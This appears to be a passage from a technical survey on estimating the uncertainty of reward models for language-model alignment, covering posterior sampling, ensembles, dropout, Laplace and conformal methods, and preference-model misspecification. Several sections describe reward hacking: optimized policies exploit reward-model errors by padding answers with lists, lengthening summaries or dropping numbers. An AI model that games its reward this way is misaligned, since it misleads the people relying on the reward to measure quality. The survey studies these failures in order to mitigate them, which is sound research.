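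**A reference for faster methods.** Cusumano-Towner and Mansinghka (2016) show how to bound an SMC sampler's divergence from the posterior using a separate gold-standard sampler, provided that the gold standard is accurate enough. For a linear head, a long HMC run takes less compute than AIS as the gold standard, but AIS can provide a second check because its errors arise differently. *Annealed Importance Sampling for Structure Learning in Bayesian Networks* finds that independent AIS runs are easy to do in parallel and give probabilistic lower bounds on the marginal likelihood. Both advantages over ordinary Markov chains would carry over to a reward head.

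### Earlier samplers of reward posteriors

Researchers sampled reward functions long before language models had reward heads. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) infer rewards from an expert's actions instead of from comparisons. In their model, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-run value under the reward function. Very different rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, if an expert keeps choosing an action that leads to one of three places, the reward could be at any of them. Ramachandran and Amir call such posteriors over rewards "typically multimodal" and prefer the posterior mean to the single most probable reward.

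Their sampler, PolicyWalk, moves over a grid of reward values and updates the optimal policy as it goes. They prove that, for N states, it converges in a number of steps that grows like N² if the prior is uniform and the largest reward is proportional to 1/N. They say the limit on reward size isn't restrictive because the rewards can be rescaled afterwards. But with a fixed confidence in the expert, such small rewards make the likelihood nearly flat, and in the proof the posterior density varies by at most a constant factor. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a posterior that has become narrow after a lot of data.

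*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduces Bayesian REX, which avoids computing optimal policies by learning from comparisons. The method freezes a network with 64 features and stores the sum of the features over each demonstration of an Atari game. With 66 preferences among 12 demonstrations, a laptop drew 100,000 samples of the reward weights in about five minutes. Brown and colleagues keep the weight vector at length 1 instead of using a Gaussian prior, so the proof that the posterior has only one mode doesn't apply, and they ran a single ordinary Markov chain for each posterior.

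They then looked at how the sampled rewards scored different ways of playing, including doing nothing:

| Game and behaviour | Mean predicted reward | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best partly trained agent | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider, doing nothing | 102.5 | −1,557 | 0 |
| Breakout, best partly trained agent | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout, agent trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370 | 401 |
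| Breakout, doing nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, doing nothing has the highest mean because the game goes on for so long, but its low 5th percentile shows that it is risky. In Breakout, the 5th percentile makes the best agent look far riskier than doing nothing. That agent plays much better than any demonstration, so its play is unfamiliar too. After Brown and colleagues added one ranked game from each of these two behaviours and sampled again, the best agent's 5th percentile rose to 289 and the mean for doing nothing fell to −5. The posterior helped identify which behaviours to ask about next, but choosing by the 5th percentile alone would have meant rejecting the best agent.

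Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, let more than the last layer vary. Their method, PreferenceEKF, writes all the weights of a small reward network as

θ = θ* + A·s

where θ* is a trained solution, A is a fixed matrix and s has only 200 coordinates. The columns of A come from the main directions in which the weights moved during a short training run. An extended Kalman filter then keeps a Gaussian over s. For each new comparison, it replaces the predicted probability with a straight-line approximation around the current mean, updates the Gaussian and discards the comparison.

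On simulated robot-control tasks with 60 queries, PreferenceEKF took 12 minutes, while sampling the last layer with NUTS, a self-tuning form of HMC, took 780. The two learned about equally well. The time difference matters less for a fixed dataset, because the sampler restarted after every query and each run took about 13 minutes. The filter's spread is not quite a posterior, because the filter assigns each label a noise variance of 0.07 and adds a little variance to every coordinate at each step. The Bradley-Terry variance for an even pair is 0.25, so the filter treats such a label as at least 3.6 times as informative as it is. Zhou and Biyik tuned these settings and found the results sensitive to them.

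Repeated approximation causes a further problem because each update treats the previous Gaussian as exact. *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning* (2026) points out that, as a result, the approximation no longer describes the true posterior after the first few updates. The paper shows that these updates can still learn the essential structure of the unknown function, but the error bars may still be wrong.

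When Zhou and Biyik used real labels from many people, none of their five methods predicted the preferences well. They suspect that the annotators' preferences have several modes, and leave particle filters, a form of SMC, to future work. They also say it is unclear whether the subspace approach will work for reward models the size of modern language models.

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published use of AIS or SMC on the posterior of a neural reward model trained on preferences. Several papers come close:

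- *QUIVER* (2026) uses SMC to infer how much a person cares about each of several objectives. It updates the weights after every answer and resamples when the ESS falls below half the number of samples. It avoids MCMC moves, so the number of distinct samples can only fall.
- *Generalized Bayesian deep reinforcement learning* (2024) uses tempered SMC with 300 samples and chooses each temperature to keep the loss of effective samples constant. The network it infers is a model of the environment, but the same schedule would work for a reward head.
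- *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) raises the likelihood to a power and leaves the prior alone, exactly as on the geometric path. But it is simulated annealing, and returns only the best reward function it finds.
- *Sequential Monte Carlo Bandits* (2018) uses SMC to track the parameters of rewards that a system observes directly, with no preferences involved.

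Ordinary Markov chains are still the usual choice. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) uses them for linear reward weights, and *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses NUTS after a faster variational method gave unreliable uncertainty estimates.

### What frozen features hide

The posterior over a head treats the features as known. If the language model gives two responses identical features, then u is zero and so is the variance of their reward difference, whatever the prior and however few comparisons there are. For example, if the features don't distinguish a real citation from an invented one, two responses that differ only in this respect will get the same reward, and the posterior will show no uncertainty about the difference. Exact sampling can't correct this, because no setting of the head gives the two responses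 different rewards.

The features may also be learned from the same preferences as the head. Brown and colleagues warn that features trained only on a few comparisons can overfit and miss what matters for the true reward. They therefore also trained their network on other tasks, such as predicting the player's action between two successive game states, which worked better than training on preferences alone. If the comparisons have already shaped the features, the posterior uses the comparisons twice, and p(D) favours the features that fit them most closely.

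*RewardUQ* finds that methods that freeze the language model benefit greatly when that model has already been tuned as a reward model. The tuned models in its comparison had been trained on about 26 million preference pairs, while its main training set for the heads had about 62,000. The head's error bars leave out any uncertainty that remained after training on the 26 million pairs.

A partial remedy is to repeat the inference on several independently trained sets of features. Suppose one set gives a reward difference of 1.0 and another gives −0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If both are equally credible, the combined variance is the average variance within each set plus the variance between their means, or 0.01 + 0.36 = 0.37. The combined standard deviation is 0.61, about six times that from either set alone. This estimate still omits any error that all the sets share.

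## What ensembles, dropout and Gaussian approximations achieve on reward models

Developers can already estimate a reward's uncertainty with ensembles, dropout or Gaussian approximations, all of which take far less computation than annealing. Researchers have mostly tested these methods by checking whether uncertain scores are more likely to be wrong, and whether penalizing uncertainty delays reward hacking.

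### How each method makes an error bar

An ensemble is a set of K reward models that differ in their random starting weights, their training data or both. The mean of their scores serves as the reward and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that ensembles of full-size models take extra memory and computation. Many developers therefore train K small heads on one frozen language model, and others train K low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter leaves a weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. Training a rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix means training 131,072 weights instead of 16.8 million.

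Dropout at test time needs only one model. The program scores each response K times, each time setting a random fraction q of the network's activations to zero, and treats the K scores like those of an ensemble. In a linear head, a feature z with weight w contributes a standard deviation of |wz| · √(q/(1 − q)), which is a third of |wz| at q = 0.1. Training on more comparisons changes this standard deviation only by changing w, so the error bar need not shrink as the posterior narrows.

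The Laplace approximation extends from a linear head to adapters if we replace the features with gradients. Let g be the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights at the trained solution, and H the Hessian over those weights. The variance of the reward is then approximately gᵀH⁻¹g. This variance can include some uncertainty that a Bayesian head misses, because two responses with identical final features can have different gradients in the lower layers.

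Reward models that predict a variance alongside each score treat the reward as a Gaussian random variable. The larger the predicted variance, the closer the predicted preference comes to 0.5. The network learns this variance from noisy labels, so it need not be large for a response unlike any in the training data.

Conformal methods hold back some labelled data and use it to correct a model's prediction intervals. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on ratings to predict a set of quantiles. Suppose these quantiles define 20 intervals, each meant to contain 5 percent of the ratings. For each held-out response, the method takes the narrowest single interval, then the narrowest block of two adjacent intervals, and so on until the block contains the true rating. It records the number of intervals in that block. For 90 percent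 coverage, it then uses the number that was sufficient for about 90 percent of the held-out responses. That number would be 18 if the quantiles were accurate, and more if they were too close together.

Of these methods, only Laplace directly approximates the posterior, and only around one solution. Under some assumptions, we can interpret dropout as a crude approximation to a posterior. Predicted variances and rating quantiles describe how labels vary, which is mostly aleatoric uncertainty. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) instead trains a model to infer a posterior over the reward from a few demonstrations.

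### When an ensemble resembles a posterior

Whether an ensemble's spread resembles a posterior depends on where its members start and what data they see. Consider again the linear reward with 10,000 evenly split comparisons between equally long answers. Suppose each member trains to convergence without a penalty on its weights. Gradient descent never changes the length weight, because no comparison depends on it, so every member keeps the length weight it started with. The thoroughness weight always converges to the best fit for the member's own data. The standard deviations across a large ensemble are then:

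| | Thoroughness weight | Length weight |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.02 | 1 |
| Same data, same start | 0 | 0 |
| Resampled data, same start | 0.02 | 0 |
| Same data, starts drawn from the prior | 0 | 1 |
| Resampled data, starts drawn from the prior | 0.02 | 1 |

Only the last ensemble matches the posterior in both directions. Ensembles of fine-tuned language models are closer to those in the second or third row, because every member starts from the same pretrained network and only the new head is random. Resampling the data doesn't help with length, where a developer most needs to know the uncertainty. A penalty that pulls the weights towards zero would be worse, because every member would end with a length weight of zero.

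### Disagreement and error

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested an ensemble of this kind. They copied one pretrained model, gave each copy a random final layer, and fine-tuned all its weights on human comparisons of summaries. They trained each copy on a random half of the comparisons, counting each one twice.

The ensemble's combined preference probabilities were well calibrated, but the disagreement among its members was not very useful. Gleave and Irving trained a model on 4,096 comparisons, each selected from 16 candidates as the one the members disagreed on most. It was no more accurate than a model trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

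To find out why, they trained an "oracle" reward model on all the human data and used it to label comparisons for a new ensemble, so that the true preference probabilities were known exactly. At best, the rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its error rose from 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42. They conclude that the uncertainty estimates are poor, and suspect that the members are too similar because they share a pretrained model.

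Even an exact posterior wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, so 0.36 is weaker evidence against the ensemble than it looks. A reward difference with a large standard deviation can still be almost right by luck. Suppose the errors are Gaussian with exactly the stated standard deviations, and these vary log-normally, with about two-thirds of them within a factor of 1.65 of the median. The rank correlation between standard deviation and absolute error is then only about 0.45. Without knowing how much the true posterior uncertainty varies between summaries, we can't tell how far 0.36 falls short of what an exact posterior would achieve. Counting how often the oracle's probabilities fell inside the ensemble's intervals would have been a direct check.

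### Ensembles against reward hacking

An imperfect error bar may still stop optimization from choosing bad responses. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this using a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. The gold model labelled the training data for ensembles of five much smaller reward models. In some experiments, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement.

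They compared three ways of combining the five scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. If four ensemble members give a response 1 and a faulty one gives it 6, the mean is 2 and the lowest score is 1. The variance is 4, so with a multiple of 0.5 the third method gives 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0.

The best-of-n experiments, which generated n responses and kept the one with the highest score, went up to n = 12,500. Optimizing the worst-case or variance-penalized score never made the gold score fall, even with noisy labels, but optimizing the mean did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over single models by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the worst-case and variance-penalized scores reduced overoptimization on their own and eliminated it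 when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less optimistic conclusion, using human preference labels for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, differing only in the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. For each task and size, the accuracy of the 25 reward models on ordinary test data had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But on the two tasks with human preferences, two reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed about the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

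An ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining seeds beat an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, a larger reward model scored best-of-n summaries higher than the original model's in 90 percent of cases when the pretraining ensemble chose them, 87.3 percent when the fine-tuning ensemble did and 85.3 percent when a single model did. The method of combining scores mattered little, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

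Reinforcement learning still produced responses that all five members scored too highly. With a reward for helpfulness, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8 percent in the human data to about half. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The ensemble showed the same tendencies as its members.

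The choice of evaluator may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking when they used a separate language model as the judge than when they used a large reward model trained on the same preferences as the ensemble. Coste and colleagues' gold model also produced the labels for their ensembles, so their experiments couldn't reveal errors that the gold model shared with the ensembles trained on its labels.

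### Errors that every member shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much of an ensemble's error its disagreement can reveal. Suppose member j's error on a response is c + uⱼ, where c is the same for every member and the uⱼ are independent. Then for J members,

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = (1 − 1/J) · Var(u)

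where disagreement is the variance of the scores across members. The shared error c appears only in the first line. With five members, a standard deviation of 1 for c and 0.3 for u, the error variance is 1.018 and the expected disagreement is 0.072. A caution discount based on the disagreement would be 14 times too small. Adding members barely helps, because even infinitely many would leave an error variance of 1, with a disagreement of 0.09. By Afrin and Shihab's formula for the effective number of independent members, these five are worth 1.07.

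We can't identify the error that all ensemble members share from their scores alone. If we add any function h(x, y) to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error, the scores stay the same. Afrin and Shihab therefore call for an outside measure of quality, but random noise in that measure can't be distinguished from a shared error. They solve this by using two measures with independent noise, such as an exact verifier and a separate language model.

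Search makes shared errors more harmful. Leaving aside errors that affect every response to a prompt equally, if the errors are roughly Gaussian with variance v, the best of n responses is overrated by at most √(2v log n) on average. In the example with n = 12,500, this limit is 4.4, but it would be 0.6 without the shared errors.

Better sampling could expose some of these errors. In the earlier example, all ensemble members start with a length weight of 0.3, so they agree on a reward for length that the data don't support. The exact posterior has a standard deviation of 1 for that weight. The lists that Eisenstein and colleagues saw may be an error of this kind, because lists were about equally common in the preferred and rejected answers in the human data. Longer summaries are a harder case because annotators did slightly prefer them, so even an exact posterior might assign high probability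 to much longer summaries being better.

### Laplace on adapters

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied the Laplace approximation to the adapter weights of a reward model with 70 million parameters. They used the same gold model as Coste and colleagues and took the best of up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts.

With the ordinary reward model, the gold score eventually fell as n increased. Subtracting a multiple of the Laplace standard deviation or variance gave considerably better gold scores. This penalty grew with n, as expected if optimization selects increasingly unfamiliar responses. An ordinary ensemble also did much better than a single model without a penalty, and an ensemble with a Laplace penalty for each member did even better.

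The formula for this combined penalty is hard to justify as a posterior variance. It assumes the members' errors are independent, so the variance of their mean is their average Laplace variance divided by the number of members. Five members with a variance of 1 each would give 0.2, and a large enough ensemble would give almost zero, even if its members shared the same errors. The formula also leaves out disagreement between the members' scores. If we instead combine the members as equally credible models, like the separately trained sets of features, the variance in this example is at least 1. A user can increase the penalty by choosing a bigger multiple, but the penalty still won't reflect how much the members disagree.

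### The broadest comparison so far

*RewardUQ* compares four of these methods under the same conditions:

- 20 small neural network heads on a frozen language model
- 8 low-rank adapters
- dropout with 20 random masks, on a language model trained directly on preferences, whose change in log-probability serves as the reward
- a Bayesian linear head with a Laplace approximation

The language models are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models, which are Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters already tuned on preferences. Adapters and dropout need more computation, so those tests stop at 4 billion parameters. The three training sets are UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 comparisons, Skywork with 77,000 and Tulu 3 with 273,000. The final tests use RewardBench, a public benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning comparisons.

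The main measure is a ranking score that rewards confident correct predictions (those whose two reward intervals don't overlap) and penalizes confident wrong ones. If T predictions are right and F are wrong, and C_T and C_F of these are confident, the score is

C_T / (T + 0.2F) − C_F / (F + 0.2T)

The results on 100 comparisons might look like this:

| Model | Right, of which confident | Wrong, of which confident | Score |
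|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, informative intervals | 80, 60 | 20, 5 | 0.58 |
| 80% accurate, intervals of zero width | 80, 80 | 20, 20 | 0.40 |
| 90% accurate, intervals of zero width | 90, 90 | 10, 10 | 0.62 |

Informative intervals raise the score considerably at the same accuracy. The third model reports no uncertainty but still scores highest because it is right more often. If its probabilities were calibrated, it would also pass the calibration limits that *RewardUQ* uses to choose settings. A high score is therefore evidence that a reward model is good, but not necessarily that its error bars are.

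The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small heads beat it on UltraFeedback. The choice of language model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods that freeze the language model did best with the Skywork models, but with ordinary Qwen3 models they did worse than adapters and dropout, which can adapt the features. Larger models scored better, but with diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

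Calibration differed little between methods. For the two models *RewardUQ* examines most closely, Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the ECE stayed below 0.1 and the error of the bounds below 0.01. Across all settings, these two errors were typically below 0.10 and 0.04, though the bound error of the small-head ensemble rose sharply at 32 billion parameters. Hahami and colleagues suggest that the standard training loss contributes to poor calibration because it turns preferences of 0.51 and 0.99 into the same hard label. They recommend keeping the annotators' confidence and training with the Brier score.

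The intervals are weak evidence of posterior accuracy, because their widths are partly arbitrary. *RewardUQ* uses two standard deviations on each side for the small-head ensemble and dropout, but half a standard deviation for the linear head. The linear head's simplified Hessian also halves the standard deviation of the thoroughness weight to 0.01, so the reported interval for that weight would extend only 0.005 on each side. It would contain about 20 percent of the posterior, compared with about 38 percent for the length weight. For three of the ten language models, the search for the best small-head ensemble settings switched off the penalty that keeps rewards centred on zero, so some of the disagreement between ensemble members may be artificial.

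*RewardUQ* doesn't use the error bars in reinforcement learning, a limit the authors chose in order to separate the quality of the estimates from the complications of training. But RewardBench contains ordinary responses, not ones that a language model found by optimizing against the reward. A method could therefore do well on RewardBench and still fail to flag errors on the optimized responses, which matter most.

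### Conformal methods

Pan and colleagues tested their quantile model on the 50 percent of test responses about which each method was most certain. They measured how well the predicted scores matched the ratings in this half, using R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain. The table also gives the mean squared error for UltraFeedback:

| Method | HelpSteer R² | UltraFeedback R² | PKU-SafeRLHF R² | UltraFeedback squared error |
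|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty, random half | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 | 1.481 |
| Dropout | 0.369 | 0.607 | 0.863 | 0.949 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 | 0.473 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 0.409 | 0.623 | 0.881 | 0.406 |
| Best baseline in each column | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 | 0.403 |
| Pan and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 | 0.383 |

The new method is best in every column, though usually not by much. The R² values can be misleading because each method keeps a different half of the responses. On UltraFeedback, the figures imply that ratings had a variance of 3.4 in the random half, 1.3 in the ensemble's half and 1.9 in the new method's half. The ensemble cut the squared error by two-thirds, but its R² rose only a little because it kept responses with similar ratings. These measures also depend on both the accuracy of the scores and the quality of the uncertainty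 estimates, and the results don't include how often the intervals contained the true rating.

Pan and colleagues say in their abstract that the method reduces reward hacking, but all their reported experiments are offline, and they leave a broader evaluation in reinforcement learning to future work. They plan to use the intervals in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In their example, a verbose response scores 20 and a good, concise one scores 8. The group's average is 9, so GRPO makes the verbose response more likely (an advantage of 1.66) and the good one less likely (−0.15).

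The method shrinks the advantages of responses with wide intervals. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 in the verbose response's score and 1 in the other three. By Pan and colleagues' formulas, the verbose response's advantage falls to 0.40, but the good response's also falls, from −0.15 to −0.22. The average score is still 9, because the unreliable score counts fully towards it. The formula for converting an interval into a noise level also seems to be off by a factor of two. It divides the full width by 1.645, but the half-width of a Gaussian 90 percent interval equals 1.645 standard deviations, so the noise variance comes out four times too large.

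In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) start from comparisons instead of ratings. They build a prediction set that contains the winner with probability at least 1 − γ, then keep every reward difference that would put the winner in that set with probability at least 1 − γ/α. If the Bradley-Terry model is right, the differences they keep include the true one with probability at least 1 − α.

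For two responses, these sets are very coarse. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, a prediction set that contains only the first response allows every reward difference of at least 1.39. A prediction set that contains both responses allows every possible difference, and such sets will be common when annotators often disagree. The guarantee is also sensitive to the preference model. If the true and assumed choice probabilities differ by 0.02 on average, the limit on the failure rate doubles from 10 to 20 percent.

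Liu and colleagues then train a language model directly on the worst case within these prediction sets. With rankings of six responses, this made the sets 2.8 percent smaller on average than ordinary preference training did, at about the same accuracy.

Both conformal guarantees hold on average over data like the held-out set. An interval with 90 percent coverage could miss the true reward of every rare answer if such answers made up only 2 percent of the data. Optimization changes which answers are common, so the guarantees no longer apply. Pan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest recalibrating during training.

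### Comparing with the exact posterior

None of these studies computed an exact posterior or a long-run approximation to one, so they can't show how accurately any method estimates posterior uncertainty. A low ECE or a better gold score doesn't show this either. Researchers usually tune the penalty's coefficient, and if a method gives a quarter of the correct variance for every response, a coefficient four times as large leads to the same choices. The discount that Hahami and colleagues derive has no tunable coefficient, so the variance itself must be correct.

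Tuning also can't fix a variance that is too small for some responses and right for others, as with thoroughness and length. The closest evidence on this point comes from image classifiers. On unfamiliar images, ten separately trained networks had only about a sixth of the epistemic entropy of a long sampling run. Those networks didn't share a pretrained model, so ensembles of reward models fine-tuned from the same one could underestimate uncertainty even more. But a good pretrained model may also leave fewer important directions undetermined.

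A researcher could test these approximations directly, with modest computation, on a linear reward head. The researcher would freeze the features, sample the weights with a long HMC run, check the samples against AIS, and compare the resulting standard deviations with those from Laplace, dropout and ensembles of linear heads. The comparison should cover reward differences for both ordinary responses and the winners of best-of-n sampling with large n. If Laplace matched the samples on both, annealing would add little for linear heads. If large gaps appeared only on the best-of-n winners, the usual tests on ordinary comparisons would have missed the errors that matter for optimization.

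## When the exact posterior is still wrong about rewards

Even perfect posterior samples would not show that the preference model is right enough to trust its posterior, which is the fifth premise of the argument for AIS. A model is misspecified when none of its parameter settings reproduces the process that generated the data. Annotators disagree, make mistakes and care about things that the dataset doesn't record, so every reward model is misspecified to some degree.

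### Narrowing around the best available fit

A misspecified model's posterior still narrows as data accumulate. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) proves that the posterior approaches a Gaussian around the pseudo-true parameter θ*, the setting whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. For the Bradley-Terry model, θ* is the setting with the lowest expected training loss, so ordinary training would also reach θ* with enough data. The posterior's width measures how precisely the data locate θ*, but not how well θ* describes anyone's preferences.

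Even as a statement about θ*, the width can be wrong. Let V be the curvature of the expected loss at θ*, and J the variance of the loss gradient from one observation. Then

posterior covariance ≈ V⁻¹/n

covariance of the estimate across datasets ≈ V⁻¹ J V⁻¹/n

If the model is right, J equals V and the two formulas agree. If the model is wrong, the credible set has the right centre but may be the wrong size. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a normal model that assumes a standard deviation of 1. If the data really have a standard deviation of 3, a 95 percent credible interval contains the true mean in only 49 percent of datasets. If the real standard deviation is 1/3, the interval practically always contains the true mean.

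A prior can also be wrong because it rules out the truth. Suppose a developer rules out negative weights on length, but annotators choose the shorter answer 60 percent of the time when two answers differ by one unit. The best permitted weight is zero. After 10,000 comparisons, the posterior is close to an exponential distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 0.001. Without the restriction, it would be centred on the correct value of −0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.02, so the restriction makes the posterior wrong and its standard deviation 20 times smaller. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) shows that posteriors concentrated at a boundary like this need a different scaling with sample size from ordinary ones. The log-concave class includes the posteriors of linear reward heads with Gaussian priors.

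### Ten thousand comparisons and a preference nobody holds

Suppose 10,000 people each compare the same two answers once. Six thousand of them prefer the thorough answer and would choose it every time. The other four thousand would always choose the terse one. With a standard normal prior on the reward difference, the posterior settles at

margin ≈ log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41

standard deviation ≈ 1/√(1 + 10,000 × 0.24) ≈ 0.02

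Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 0.41 describes a person who chooses the thorough answer 60 percent of the time, but no annotator behaves this way.

As a forecast about the next person drawn from the same population, 60 percent is correct, so it would pass a calibration test. The error bar is also correct as a measure of uncertainty about how the population divides. But it can't be used to predict whether a particular user will like the answer. With λ = 0.1, the caution discount is 0.002, although four users in ten firmly prefer the other answer.

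The error bar itself becomes wrong if the same people label repeatedly. Suppose 100 annotators made 100 of the comparisons each. The likelihood still treats these as 10,000 independent choices, but they contain only 100 independent opinions. Between random groups of 100 people, the margin varies with a standard deviation of about 0.20, ten times the posterior standard deviation. The 95 percent interval contains the population's margin only if exactly 60 of the 100 people prefer the thorough answer, which happens 8 percent of the time.

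### When pooling reverses a majority

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the annotators' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the annotator's identity and the instruction they received, if some were told to reward helpfulness and others harmlessness.

They prove that, when every pair of alternatives is equally common in the data, the fitted Bradley-Terry rewards rank the alternatives by Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each alternative by its average chance of beating the others. The result can contradict the direct comparisons. Suppose 60 percent of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. The best Bradley-Terry fit is then:

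| Comparison | Annotators who choose the first | Best Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

Answer A beats the other answers 60 percent of the time on average and answer B does so 70 percent of the time, so B gets the higher reward. With 10,000 comparisons of each pair, B's reward is 0.31 higher than A's, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.018. But people choose A more often when they compare A and B directly, so the difference in reward is 17 standard deviations on the wrong side of zero as a prediction of that choice. If the dataset had not included answer C, A would have had the higher reward.

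Ranking B first may be a sensible compromise, since nobody puts it last, but the posterior is nearly certain of a false statement about the annotators. An evaluator could see this from the A–B comparisons alone. However, preference datasets seldom contain the same pair many times, and a calibration measure that groups different pairs by predicted probability can average such errors away.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. In a hypothetical case from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from richer families who would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Suppose 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of value when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20 percent gain 10. Mentioning it then adds 1.2 units per user on average, assuming these units can be compared between people.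 But the fitted reward is 1.39 lower for mentioning the grant than for leaving it out, and collecting more labels only concentrates the posterior around that difference.

### Wrong assumptions about how people choose

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes a particular relation between rewards and errors. If annotators choose one answer 99 percent of the time, the model implies a reward margin of 4.6. But if 1 percent of all choices are accidental, the true margin could be arbitrarily large. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in inferred rewards if an adversary picks the biases. They also identify assumptions, which they consider reasonable, under which the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model.

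*Human irrationality* (2021) compares a learner given the correct model of a person's irrationality with one that always assumes Boltzmann rationality, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to sequences of actions. The wrong assumption harmed reward inference much more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person who looks only four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because a more distant one is beyond that range. The learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the distant reward can't be much better. A learner with the correct model would avoid this mistake, and some kinds of irrationality even make rewards easier to infer when modeled correctly.

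### Responses unlike the training data

Training a language model against a reward changes which responses it tends to produce, so the reward model soon has to score responses unlike those it learned from. This is covariate shift if the relation between responses and preferences stays the same. Bayesian averaging is supposed to help because parameter settings that all fit the old data should give different scores to the new responses.

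Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found that Bayesian averaging can make image classifiers less accurate when the test images differ from the training images. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, a network averaged over long HMC runs was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than a single trained network. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, its accuracy was 44 percent, compared with 69 percent for the single network. When they trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits and tested them on photographs of house numbers, the Bayesian average was nearly 20 points less accurate than the single network.

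The handwritten digits show why. Their corner pixels are always zero (black) in the training data, so the weights on those pixels never affect the training loss. Like the length weight in the earlier example, these weights keep their full prior spread in the posterior. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes them to zero, so the single network's output doesn't change if noise later brightens a corner. But every posterior sample multiplies the brightened pixel by a random number. The same thing happens whenever some linear combination of the inputs is constant throughout the training data.

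In a linear reward model, these random weights would average out and affect only the error bar. In a network, they can also change the average. Suppose the data have fixed the outgoing weight of a ReLU unit at 1, and for a new response the familiar features give the unit an input of exactly zero. The response also has a value of 3 on a feature that was always zero in training, whose weight w has a standard normal prior. The unit then adds max(0, 3w) to the reward. A single trained network sets w to zero and adds nothing. Under the posterior, the unit adds 1.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.75, even though no annotator has seen the feature.

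Izmailov and colleagues distinguish this from misspecification, because their model contains a good solution, which the single network finds, but the posterior fails to narrow in some directions. They propose a prior with low variance in the directions that don't vary in the training data, which makes the classifiers more robust. In a reward model, if the prior standard deviation of w were 0.1, the unsupported bonus would fall to 0.12, but the error bar would also fall to 0.18, so a user would lose most of the warning that the feature is unfamiliar. That warning is useful to a system that can avoid uncertain responses, whereas random weights only hurt a classifier because it has to name a class for every image.

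### Choosing the highest score

Optimization picks responses because they score well, so it favours those whose scores are too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the effect with three alternatives that all have a true value of zero. If each estimate is unbiased and has an independent error with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 on average. With 30 alternatives it is about 2, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* points out.

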